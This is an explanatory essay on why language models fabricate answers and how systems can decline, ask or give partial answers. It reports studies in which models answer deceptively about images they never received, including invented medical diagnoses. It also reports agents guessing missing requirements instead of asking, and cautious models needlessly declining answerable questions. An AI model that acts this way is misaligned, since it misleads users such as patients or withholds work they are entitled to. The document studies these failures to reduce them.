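Sometimes a user thinks they have supplied an input that the system never received. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of this situation using CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. OpenAI removed all the images and measured how often models responded deceptively, for instance by answering as though they could see the chart. The rate was 87% for o3 and 9% for GPT-5's reasoning version, which OpenAI had trained on requests with important content removed.

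The improvement didn't last. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) repeated the test four months later with GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking, and separated questions with strict output requirements from the rest.

| Output requirements | GPT-5.1 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 34.3% | 88.8% |
| Lenient | 34.1% | 54.0% |

A strict format requirement such as "Only output an integer" leaves no room to mention that the image is missing. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 prioritized the formatting instruction over abstaining. Developers who need replies in a fixed format should therefore include a value that means "input missing" and make the software treat it as a failure. This wouldn't solve the whole problem, since the problem also became more common when the format was lenient.

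Other companies' models behave similarly. For *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote questions about images in 20 categories and sent them, without the images, to models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind common in evaluations, most did so 90 to 100% of the time. The researchers also asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose five types of medical image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. It reported diseases more often than normal findings, and its common diagnoses included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A model could therefore give an alarming diagnosis to a patient whose photograph failed to upload.

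Checking whether answers are correct won't reliably reveal that a model has made up a missing input. Asadi and colleagues found that, without any images, four models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard image benchmarks, because the wording of the questions often reveals the answer. A model can therefore answer correctly while describing an image it never received.

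Ordinary software can check whether an image is attached, and a fail-closed system should do this before the model runs. Checking that it is the right image is harder. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026), training eliminated invented answers about blank images. The remaining errors involved genuine images of the right kind but not the one in question, such as someone else's chest X-ray. The trained model also needlessly declined to answer about some valid images.

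### Agents that ask or assume

A software agent that guesses at a missing requirement may build on the guess for hours before anyone sees the result. Standard tests rarely measure whether an agent would ask instead. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that by September 2026 agents had reached 97% on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software repair tasks. But that benchmark and its successors assume a sound specification and grade only whether the code satisfies it.

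*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 software and database tasks, each with three to five necessary details removed or obscured. One task asks for the number of "quick pit stops" in a racing database without defining "quick". The agent can question a simulated colleague, who supplies a detail only when asked about it. The table shows the share of tasks completed in at least one of three attempts.

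| Model | Database tasks, details supplied | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, details supplied | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex obtained 14% of the missing details and Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61%. About 55% of each model's questions were relevant, so the difference came mainly from how much they asked. Gemini obtained almost as many details as Claude, but only 36% of its questions were relevant.

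Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents could almost never complete by guessing, so these results exaggerate how often an ordinary assumption would ruin a task. The scoring is also demanding, since an agent with a 90% chance of obtaining each of four details would obtain all four only 66% of the time. But the agents completed most of the same tasks when given the details, which is strong evidence that they failed because they didn't ask for what they needed.

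Some gaps appear only after work begins. When the researchers stopped Claude from inspecting the database, the share of missing details it obtained fell from 61% to 11%. This affected contradictory instructions least, because both statements often appear in the request itself. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) similarly found that models recognise explicit contradictions far better than missing information. When information is missing, they often invent something instead of declining.

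The newest models do much better when told to ask first. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from freelance software jobs that each paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request, inspects the files and can question a simulated client without limit. It must then build the software without further replies. GPT-6 Astra passed all the acceptance tests on 67% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 63% and Claude Fable 5.1 on 60%. The lowest-scoring of the nine models did so on 39%.

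A separate test asked each agent to explain the client's requirements after the conversation. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 87.5%, so it hadn't fully understood what the client wanted. Agents that scored higher on this test also tended to deliver more working software, with a correlation of 0.89 across the nine models. The agents' instructions explicitly required them to ask, so these results don't show how often they would have done so otherwise.

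The two benchmarks support exploring first, then asking the important questions together in one message, and then building. In the real client conversations behind *SWE-Clar*, an average of 69% of the requirements revealed later came up within the first quarter of the recorded exchange. An agent should still be able to ask again, since exploration won't expose every gap.

### Too many questions, or no reply

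An agent that asks about everything is no better than one that never asks. Trinh and colleagues give the example of an agent that asks 50 questions to obtain four of five missing details. With a penalty of 0.2 points per question, it would lose 10 points on a task worth 1. Their main score combines the share of questions that are relevant with the share of missing details obtained, and this agent would score 14.5%. OpenAI monitors its models for "Requesting Unnecessary Confirmations", which it counts as a form of deception.

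Users may also ignore a question, or leave before they see it. If $r$ is the chance of a useful reply and $V$ is the value of the best action without one, the system should ask when

$$r(1-V) > c$$

In the earlier example with a 60/40 split, the best action without a reply is to abstain, so $V = 0$ and asking is worthwhile if the chance of a reply exceeds 20%. With a 90/10 split and the same penalty of 3, answering immediately is worth 0.6 points, so asking is worthwhile only if the chance of a reply exceeds 50%. A system running overnight with nobody to reply should therefore ask less often than one in a live conversation.

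If the user doesn't reply, a fail-closed system should treat its best guess as unconfirmed. It can first check whether the answer is the same for every value the missing input could take, as with the patient who has already had a stroke, and give the answer if it is. Otherwise, the threshold for answering falls back to the one that applies when the system can't ask, which is 0.75 with a penalty of 3. The system can then answer using a reading with a calibrated 90% chance of being right and state what it assumed. If the reading has only a 60% chance, which was also too low before the system asked, the system should withhold the definite answer and name the missing input, so the user can supply it later without starting again.

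An agent in the middle of a long task doesn't have to stop all work when information is missing. If a client hasn't said which cancellations qualify for a refund, the agent can build the booking pages and leave the refund rule unset, but it shouldn't invent a rule and issue refunds under it.

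## What can a system offer short of the full answer?

If the user doesn't reply, or nobody can supply the missing fact, a system can still give a limited answer instead of guessing or staying silent. It may be able to give the decade of someone's birth but not the day, or to support most of a biography. The conditional figures for the loan were one such answer, and the table lists the main kinds.

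| Response | Example | When it is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Less specific fact | "In the 1870s" instead of an exact date | The system can support the decade, and the user couldn't have worked it out from the question |
| Range | "The score is 1 or 2" | The known inputs, or tests on past questions, show that the true value rarely falls outside it |
| Conditional answer | "By population, the largest US city is New York" | The reply states the condition |
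| Supported part of a longer answer | A biography with no date of birth | The rest is still true without the missing part, and the reply mentions the gap |
| Nearest answerable question | "I have sales for May, but not for June" | The user can see that the question has changed |
| Handover to a person | "A pharmacist needs to confirm this dose" | Someone qualified will actually deal with it |

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* (Jiang, Liu and Van Durme, 2025) uses the example of the largest US city, which is New York by population but Sitka, Alaska, by area. A system that doesn't know which the user meant can confidently give both answers.

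Any of these responses can be wrong, so each has to pass the gate just as a full answer would. Each also has to be useful. The range in the table, which comes from the earlier stroke-score example, is certain to be right, but the doctor can't tell from it whether the patient is at high risk.

### Backing off to a coarser answer

Suppose a user asks when someone was born, and the system's calibrated probabilities of being correct are 0.15 for the exact date it would give, 0.55 for the year and 0.92 for the decade. The simplest rule is to give the most specific answer whose probability exceeds the correctness threshold $t$. The system would then give the decade if $t = 0.9$ and the year if $t = 0.5$. If $t = 0.95$, it would have to try the century or abstain. The probability can't fall as the answer gets less specific, because anyone born on that date was also born in that year and that decade.

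This rule counts a correct decade as worth as much as a correct date, which it usually isn't. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, score a correct answer by how far it narrows down a period of 1,000 years:

$$G = \frac{\log(1000/w)}{\log(365{,}000)}$$

where $w$ is the length in years of the period the answer names. An exact date scores 1, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. If a correct answer earns $G$ points instead of 1 and an error still costs $L$, answering beats abstaining only if

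$$p > \frac{L}{L+G}$$

A threshold of 0.9 for exact dates implies a penalty of 9 points. The formula then gives a threshold of 0.96 for the decade, so the system should abstain at 0.92 confidence after all. If the penalty is only 1 point, the decade is the best choice, because it earns 0.25 points on average, while the year loses 0.15 and the exact date loses 0.70. How much each answer is worth depends on the user. Someone who only wants to know which of two composers was older may find the decade as useful as the date. Where coarse answers are worth less, however, a developer should set a higher threshold for them.

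Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, brought this idea to question answering with language models. When they asked ChatGPT several times when Mark Bils, a professor, was born, it gave three different dates, all in the correct year, 1958. Their method samples several answers to a question and has a model state what they have in common, or reply "I don't know" if they share nothing meaningful.

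To test this, Yona and colleagues built GRANOLA-EQ, a set of 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 acceptable answers each, ordered from specific to general. The smaller of their two models, PaLM 2-M, got half of the questions wrong when it answered normally. Allowing it to say "I don't know" lowered that to a little over a third, and so did combining answers. But the model left about 20% of questions unanswered when it could say "I don't know", and only about 7% when it combined answers. Combining also made more of its replies correct but coarse, about 20% compared with 5%. Some of those may have been lucky guesses, because, as Yona and colleagues point out, a model could guess "Russia" as a birthplace just from a Russian-sounding name.

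Ellinger and Groh tried training models to give the coarser answer directly, without sampling several answers at the time of use. For each training question about a birth or death, they generated 20 answers and found the most specific value that at least 16 of the answers supported. They then trained the model to give that value, or "I don't know" if there was none. For comparison, they cut the original models' dates down to the year. This raised accuracy from 38% to 75% for Ministral 3 3B and from 50% to 83% for Gemma 4 31B, so the models often had the year right when they got the day wrong.

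With 1 point deducted for each error, training gave Ministral a higher average score than this cut did (0.30 against 0.15), but gave Gemma, the largest of the four models, a lower one (0.16 against 0.30). On types of question absent from training, the original Gemma gave the better response in 1,103 comparisons. In 916 of these, the trained version gave a wrong answer where the original had abstained. Coarser answers reduce fabrication when they replace unsupported detail, but can increase it when they replace "I don't know", so a model trained this way still needs a gate.

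An answer can also become so coarse that it is useless. Jiang and colleagues trained a model to make claims less specific as the required confidence rose. It changed one man's birth date to the year 1994, and then to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate". The second version is almost meaningless and doesn't follow from the original date. Scoring rules can encourage such answers. Ellinger and Groh compared their models with a baseline that gave only generic answers, such as "an author" when asked who wrote a book. Under a rule that ranked any correct answer above a wrong one, the baseline won more often than it lost against every model. A developer therefore needs to set a minimum level of detail, below which the system says it doesn't know.

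### Removing claims from a long answer

When only a few claims in a long answer are doubtful, a system can remove them and keep the rest, as Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) do in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*. A language model first splits the answer into claims. The system scores each claim, for example by generating five more answers and counting how many contain it, and deletes every claim that scores below a threshold. The model then joins the remaining claims into a new text.

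The threshold comes from a set of calibration answers whose claims people have checked. In each answer, the highest-scoring false claim shows how strict the threshold must be to leave only true ones. The method sorts these scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $n$ is the number of calibration answers, $\alpha$ is the tolerated failure rate and the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 answers and a tolerance of 10%, this is the 90th score, and a threshold just above it removes every false claim from 90 of the 99 answers. If new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, the next filtered answer has at least a 90% chance of containing no false claims. This is a demanding standard, because an answer with nineteen true claims and one false one counts as a failure.

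Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4, with 50 prompts from each of three datasets. Only 25 to 30% of GPT-4's biographies were free of false claims, and raising this to 80% meant removing about half of the claims. Raising the share of fully correct answers by about 15 percentage points meant removing a quarter of the claims on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and a tenth on competition mathematics. Because there were so few calibration answers, the share of fully correct answers varied between calibration samples, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

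If the filter removes every claim, the empty answer contains no false claims and counts as a success. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) shows how much this can matter. Rehman and Yeh had GPT-6 Luna search for documents and answer from them, then filtered the model's claims with a target of 95%.

| Question set | Questions with any answer left | Claims kept | Remaining answers fully supported |
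|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 51% | 43% | 96% |
| HotpotQA (linked facts) | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | 17% | 11% | 89% |

On Natural Questions, 65% of answers were fully supported before filtering, and the share was much higher among the answers that survived. But the overall success rate of about 98% counts empty answers as successes, and they make up 83 points of it. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports the same problem, with only 78% and 72% of non-empty answers fully supported in two cases. Anyone who quotes the guarantee should therefore also report how many questions still get an answer.

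The small calibration set explains part of the loss. Rehman and Yeh calibrated on 30 answers at a time, and for a 95% target the formula gives $k = 30$. The threshold is therefore the highest score of any unsupported claim in the set, so one such claim with a high score can make the filter delete most of what the system writes. The scores also measured how similar a claim was to the documents, not whether the documents supported it.

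Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that small models trained to judge whether a text supports a claim scored claims as well as or better than large models asked for their confidence, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But the guarantee failed when the questions differed from the calibration set, or when the researchers added distracting material. They also propose measuring whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, which is closer to what a user cares about than the number of claims kept.

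A system can often make a doubtful claim less specific instead of deleting it. In 2023, Google's chatbot Bard said in a demonstration that the James Webb Space Telescope had taken the "very first pictures" of a planet outside our solar system. The claim would have been true if Bard had said only that the telescope had taken pictures of such planets. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) uses this example to introduce a method in which the model writes increasingly vague versions of each doubtful claim, with deletion as the last option. The system keeps the most specific version whose confidence exceeds a threshold.

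Goren and colleagues compared rewriting claims in vaguer terms with deleting them, using five models and two sets of questions that call for long answers. Averaged over different amounts of retained information, the error rate was 10 to 36% lower with rewriting, and the largest improvement was for GPT-5.2 writing biographies. Rewriting takes more computation, and the model may introduce a mistake when it reassembles the text. When a claim has a useful vaguer version, though, rewriting is a better default than deletion.

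### Bounding and hedging

A system can also express doubt by adding a word such as "probably", but this doesn't make the answer less specific. Ellinger and Groh give the example "probably March 10, 1879" for Einstein's date of birth. The reader can't tell whether the doubt concerns the day, the month or the year, and may remember the date but forget the "probably". Einstein was born on 14 March 1879, so "in 1879" would have been true and left the reader no false date to remember.

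A bounded answer can also be checked. If a model says that someone was born "in the 1870s" and the person was born in 1881, the answer is wrong, so a developer can count how often such answers fail. A hedged answer such as "It may have been 10 March" is hard to prove wrong whatever the true date is. Percentages express uncertainty more clearly than words, but Jiang and colleagues note that "an 80% chance" could describe how sure the model is rather than how often such answers are right.

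Hedges can still help if they appear mainly on wrong answers. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 142 factual questions, each asked in full and again without its subject, as in "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models hedged 25% of their wrong answers and 11% of their correct ones, so a gate that blocked every hedged answer would miss three-quarters of the errors. When the subject was missing, the models asked for clarification or declined about a third of the time. Of the 471 answers they attempted, only 27 stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context, which suggests that models rarely give conditional answers unless a developer asks for them.

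How readers respond to a hedge depends partly on what else the message contains. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026), 210 people read recorded exchanges in which a person told an AI model which puzzle piece to place. They judged whether the model had chosen the right piece, usually without seeing which one it had chosen. When they read the model's original messages, which often just repeated the instruction, participants accepted 78% of wrong placements and couldn't tell them from correct ones.

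The researchers then added a precise description of the chosen piece, and a hedge whenever the choice was wrong. Acceptance of wrong placements fell to 36%, while participants still accepted 74% of correct ones. But the researchers could place these hedges only because they already knew which placements were wrong. When they instead placed hedges according to the model's own uncertainty, which barely predicted its errors, participants deferred to the hedges without making better decisions. A system should therefore test whether its hedges match its errors before using them. The description is useful regardless, because the reader can compare it with the request.

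### When a partial answer misleads

The main objection to partial answers is that they can mislead by what they omit. In one of Mohri and Hashimoto's own examples, GPT-4 was asked about John Estes. It listed four people of that name, including a blues musician and an American football player, and said it couldn't tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer described only the musician. This counts as a success under their method because every remaining claim was true, but a user asking about the footballer would have received an answer about someone else with no sign that anything was missing.

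*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) adapts the method to reasoning problems and identifies the assumption behind it, that an answer is factual if each of its claims is. That assumption fails when one claim qualifies another. Suppose an answer says that a drug is safe for adults, and then that pregnant women should not take it. If the filter removes only the second claim, the first becomes dangerous. A system should therefore filter a rule and its exceptions as a single claim.

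The reply should also mention what it leaves out. Someone who asks for a date and gets a decade can tell that the answer is incomplete, but gaps are harder to see in a long text. A reader of a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, another of Mohri and Hashimoto's examples, may not notice that the filter has removed his date and place of birth. A better version would add that the system couldn't confirm when or where he was born. It shouldn't repeat the deleted date, since "he may have been born on 30 July 1942" would reintroduce the doubtful claim.

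Giving the reason for not answering in full helps the user decide what to do next. For example, if no source gives a requested date, the user can look elsewhere, and if two sources disagree, the user may want to see both. Goren and colleagues also recommend telling readers when a system has reduced the detail.

Answering a different question is a more serious problem, because the reply may look complete, as Aletheia's valid but useless proofs did. Changing the question is acceptable if the user can see the change and reject it. Yona and colleagues suggest narrowing "When was Mark Bils born?" to "In what year was Mark Bils born?" This works if the reply states the new question. Wu's database system goes further by listing the nearest questions and letting the user choose.

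If a system hands a question over to a human reviewer but sends only a fluent draft to approve, the reviewer may accept its errors as readily as the participants in the puzzle study did. The system should instead send the original question, the evidence it found and the specific point it couldn't settle.

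## Why do models guess, and can training make them decline instead?

Every method so far works around the model's tendency to answer. If training could teach models to decline when they lack grounds, a gate would have fewer fabrications to catch. Kalai and colleagues trace the tendency to two stages of training. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, produces some fabrications even if every training document is true. Later training could remove many of them, but developers judge the results with tests that reward guessing. An earlier version of the work, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compares models to students who bluff in exams because a blank answer earns nothing.

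### Why pretraining produces fabrications

The argument about pretraining links writing true statements to recognising them. Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half are errors picked at random from all the plausible ones. A language model can take this test without extra training because it assigns a probability to every text. Software labels a statement valid if its probability is above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, where $|\mathcal{E}|$ is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

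$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

where $\text{err}$ is the share of the model's own output that is wrong, $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of the test it gets wrong, and $|\mathcal{V}|$ is the number of valid statements. The last term, $\delta$, is the gap between how often the model generates texts above the cut-off and how often such texts occur in real writing. Pretraining pushes these two figures together, so $\delta$ is normally small.

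The factor of 2 comes from comparing the test error with the model's rate of generating errors. The software mislabels each false statement whose probability is above the cut-off, which adds $1/(2|\mathcal{E}|)$ to the test error. The model generates that statement with a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, more than twice as much. True statements below the cut-off also add to the test error. The model gives the texts below the cut-off about the right total probability, but there are too few true ones to account for much of it, so most of it goes to errors.

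A model therefore can't write true birthdays reliably unless it can tell true birthdays from false ones. Each person has 364 wrong dates and no pattern that picks out the right one, so a model can learn the date only by encountering it. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues prove a second bound, which holds with at least 99% probability:

$$\text{err} \ge s - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

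Here $N$ is the number of training examples, $s$ is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else in the data, and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question. If 20% of a billion examples are one-off birthdays and $\delta$ is zero, the model must get at least 18.9% wrong. One-off facts matter because their share indicates how much the data has left out, by an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the birthdays in a sample appear only once, about a fifth of the next ones drawn will be new.

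This explains why models rarely get capital cities wrong, since those appear again and again. It doesn't explain every fabrication, because invented references have been a prominent problem even though published articles are usually mentioned in several places. Kalai and colleagues suggest that some errors arise because a model represents the facts poorly, as when it miscounts letters because it processes tokens instead. In the 2025 version of the work, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in ten separate trials.

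Adding "I don't know" to the training text would not remove the bound, because the bound already covers data with many abstentions. A model that always said "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would no longer match its training text, so $\delta$ would be large. The theorem therefore limits what pretraining can achieve but does not rule out improvement through later training.

### Tests that reward guessing

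Most tests deduct nothing for an error and give no credit for "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy, although it made almost four times as many errors.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential evaluations and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may give "I don't know" 3 or 4 points out of ten and an answer containing factual errors 5 or 6. The mathematics of the incentive to guess is clearly correct, but it is less certain that these tests are the main reason fabrication persists, because the argument assumes that developers choose models and training methods by such scores.

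Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer with each question, which they call an *open rubric*. They tested this with a simple method for reducing fabrication, in which a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its answers agree. If they agree, it gives the first answer, and otherwise it abstains. The table shows SimpleQA scores without and with this method. When the prompt includes the scoring rule, abstaining earns half credit, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1.

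| Model | Accuracy, stakes unstated | Score with penalty of 1, stakes unstated | Score with penalty of 1, stakes stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

For Gemini, the rule withheld about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the rule because it loses right answers. Penalising wrong answers in the scoring is enough to make the rule worth adopting, whether or not the prompt mentions the penalty.

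Stating the penalty for errors in the prompt makes more difference when there is no penalty. The prompt then tells the model to make its best guess. This instruction raised Claude's accuracy from 0.37 to 0.46 even without the agreement rule, because Claude had been losing marks under ordinary accuracy scoring by declining questions it could sometimes answer. The same instruction raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. An open rubric therefore lets a cautious model compete on accuracy without guessing the rest of the time.

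Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without one are closer to real use. A model could learn to abstain when a prompt includes a penalty for wrong answers but still guess in ordinary conversation. An operator can partly address this by stating the stakes in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's message.

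However, Zong and colleagues' tests showed that telling models the penalty for a wrong answer is not enough by itself. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models in the table scored below zero without the agreement rule, so they would have done better by declining every question. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found that 11 leading models responded even less when told about penalties of up to 100 points. On questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time and got more than 10% wrong. The models in the SimpleQA experiment did abstain more as the threshold rose, perhaps because models can detect that an obscure fact is unfamiliar more readily than they can detect a flaw in their own reasoning.

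### Editing the training examples

Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on example answers, can make it guess more. When the examples contain facts the model doesn't know, it learns to state things without knowing them. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on correct answers to factual questions. When the model had no documents to consult, its average rate of wrong answers across four question sets rose from 53% to 75%.

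*Refusal-aware fine-tuning* tries to prevent this by changing the training examples. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) describes an early version, R-Tuning, in which a model answers each training question once. If the model is wrong, the developer replaces the correct answer in the example with "I don't know". Wei and colleagues used a variant that replaces the answer only if the model fails all 256 attempts. In the same test, this reduced wrong answers from 53% to 34%, but it also reduced correct answers from 32% to 20%.

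*High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* (Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues, 2026) edits parts of answers instead of replacing them whole. HALT starts with the pretrained model's answer to each training question. Software splits the answer into claims or steps, and a larger model, Llama 3 405B, compares them with reference material. In a biography, HALT deletes the false claims and keeps the rest. In a mathematical solution or a program, where each step depends on earlier ones, it replaces everything from the first error onwards with "Unsure from here". The model then trains on the edited answers and learns to stop at about the point where it can no longer answer correctly. To make the model more cautious, a developer can sample several answers to each question and edit one of the less accurate ones.

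The researchers trained a cautious version of Llama 3 70B, the HALT model, on biographies, mathematics, medicine and code. It got 87% of its claims and steps right, compared with 51% after standard fine-tuning. But it supplied only 25% of the correct content that full answers required, about half as much as the standard model. Very roughly, if full answers needed 100 steps, the standard model would give 47 right and 45 wrong, while the HALT model would give 25 right and 4 wrong. This trade-off is worthwhile for medical facts but not for code, because an incomplete program seldom runs.

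HALT also depends on the accuracy of the model that marks the training answers. *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)* reports that that model mislabelled an average of 0.3 out of 9.6 claims per biography, but 1.1 out of 7.9 lines per program. HALT also requires training a separate model for each level of caution.

### Rewards for declining

In reinforcement learning, a model answers a question several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Reasoning models usually get 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so, as on an ordinary test, a wrong guess scores no worse than declining to answer. A three-way reward scores abstentions and errors differently. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to work by Godin and colleagues in 2019.

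Wei and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. They train the model with GRPO, which compares each attempt's score with the average for the same question. If the model abstains on one of two attempts and fabricates on the other, abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely. If abstaining also earned −1, the comparison would not favour either attempt. When most attempts at a question are correct, abstaining scores below average and becomes less likely.

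The researchers trained on one set of questions and tested on that set and three others. The table gives average results for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Right, no documents | Wrong, no documents | Right, with documents | Wrong, with documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | 32% | 53% | 38% | 54% |
| R-Tuning | 20% | 34% | 40% | 49% |
| Two-way reward | 37% | 63% | 52% | 48% |
| Three-way reward | 31% | 21% | 44% | 19% |

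The two-way reward produced the most right answers and almost eliminated abstention, which supports the claim that scoring by accuracy teaches models to guess. With documents, the three-way reward produced 8 fewer right answers per 100 questions than the two-way reward, but also 29 fewer wrong ones. It also produced fewer wrong answers than the untrained model, while the number of right answers fell only slightly or even rose.

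Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. On one question set, raising it from 0 to 0.5 points cut wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8% and right answers from 56.6% to 50.5%. They conclude that 0 is best, but they compare the versions by subtracting the share of wrong answers from the share of right ones, which assumes a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer. By the threshold formula, a model rewarded 0.5 points for abstaining should answer only when its confidence is above 0.75, which is the right threshold for a penalty of 3. With that penalty, the version trained with the 0.5 reward scores higher, at about 3 points per 100 questions against −2. The best training reward therefore depends on the same judgement about harm as the gate's threshold.

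Mohamadi and colleagues vary the penalty for an error instead. They trained models on logic puzzles in which each character always lies or always tells the truth. With a penalty of 1, errors fell from about 15% to below 2%, and the model abstained on 60% of the harder puzzles and 10% of the easier ones. With a penalty of 10, the model declined 97% of the easier puzzles after 80 training steps but only 10% by step 300, though it still declined almost all the harder ones. Stopping this run too early would therefore have produced a model that declined many easier puzzles unnecessarily. With a penalty of 20, the model ended up declining everything, and longer training does not appear to have helped.

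On competition mathematics, larger penalties for wrong answers prevented more errors but lost far more right answers for each error prevented. A penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25%, while right answers fell by about 1 point to 87.6%. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model abstained on 34% of problems and solved about 63%. Compared with no penalty, a penalty of 10 lost about three right answers for each wrong one it prevented.

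A system can recover some of those answers by passing each declined problem to a less cautious model. Mohamadi and colleagues reached 90% accuracy this way on the mathematics problems, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. But the last model in their chain had been trained without any penalty and answered almost everything. The chain found answers efficiently, but it would fail closed only if a gate checked the last model's output or the chain ended with a model that could still decline.

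### One model for every threshold

Training a separate model for each penalty is expensive, and an operator may need several thresholds at once. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets out goals for a single adjustable model. It should be at least as accurate as a model with standard training when the threshold is zero, and it should fabricate less as the threshold rises, without retraining. Mohamadi and colleagues tried training one model with different penalties in the prompt, but the model responded only weakly to them.

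He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, explain why an earlier attempt of this kind failed completely. Suppose a model attempts a question eight times, abstaining four times and giving four wrong answers. With a threshold of 0.5, each error loses 1 point, and with 0.9 it loses 9. GRPO subtracts the average reward and then divides by the standard deviation, so an abstention counts as +1 and an error as −1 at both thresholds, and the larger penalty makes no difference. It has some effect only when the attempts include correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which was rare.

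Their method omits the division, so larger penalties have larger effects. That creates another problem, because the penalty grows without limit as the threshold $p$ approaches 1, and a few errors at high thresholds can dominate training. He and colleagues therefore multiply all the rewards at each threshold by

$$(1-p)^b$$

and raise $b$ gradually from 0 to 1. The multiplier is the same for right answers, errors and abstentions, so it doesn't change which of them is best for a given chance of being right. Early in training the model gets a strong signal about the threshold, and later the updates become more stable.

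They trained a model with 4 billion parameters and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the threshold in the prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, abstention rose from about 19% to 49%, and accuracy among the answers given rose from about 68% to 81%. The model had learned to adjust, but at 0.9 it still fell 9 points short of the accuracy requested. Raising the threshold over this range removed roughly 14 right answers and 16 wrong ones per 100 questions. A system that needs 90% accuracy would still need a separate gate to check the model's answers.

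### Rewards for stated confidence

Another approach leaves the decision to the gate and trains the model to give it a better confidence figure. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model state a confidence $q$ with each answer and use the reward

$$R = c-(q-c)^2$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 points on average if it states 70%, and 0.40 if it claims certainty. In general, the expected reward for honest confidence is the square of the chance of being right, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

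Some penalties for bad confidence estimates would favour answers the model knows are wrong. With a penalty based on the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, an answer with a 50% chance of being right would score about −0.19 points on average. The model could score 0 by giving an answer it knew was wrong and stating 0% confidence. The squared penalty removes this incentive.

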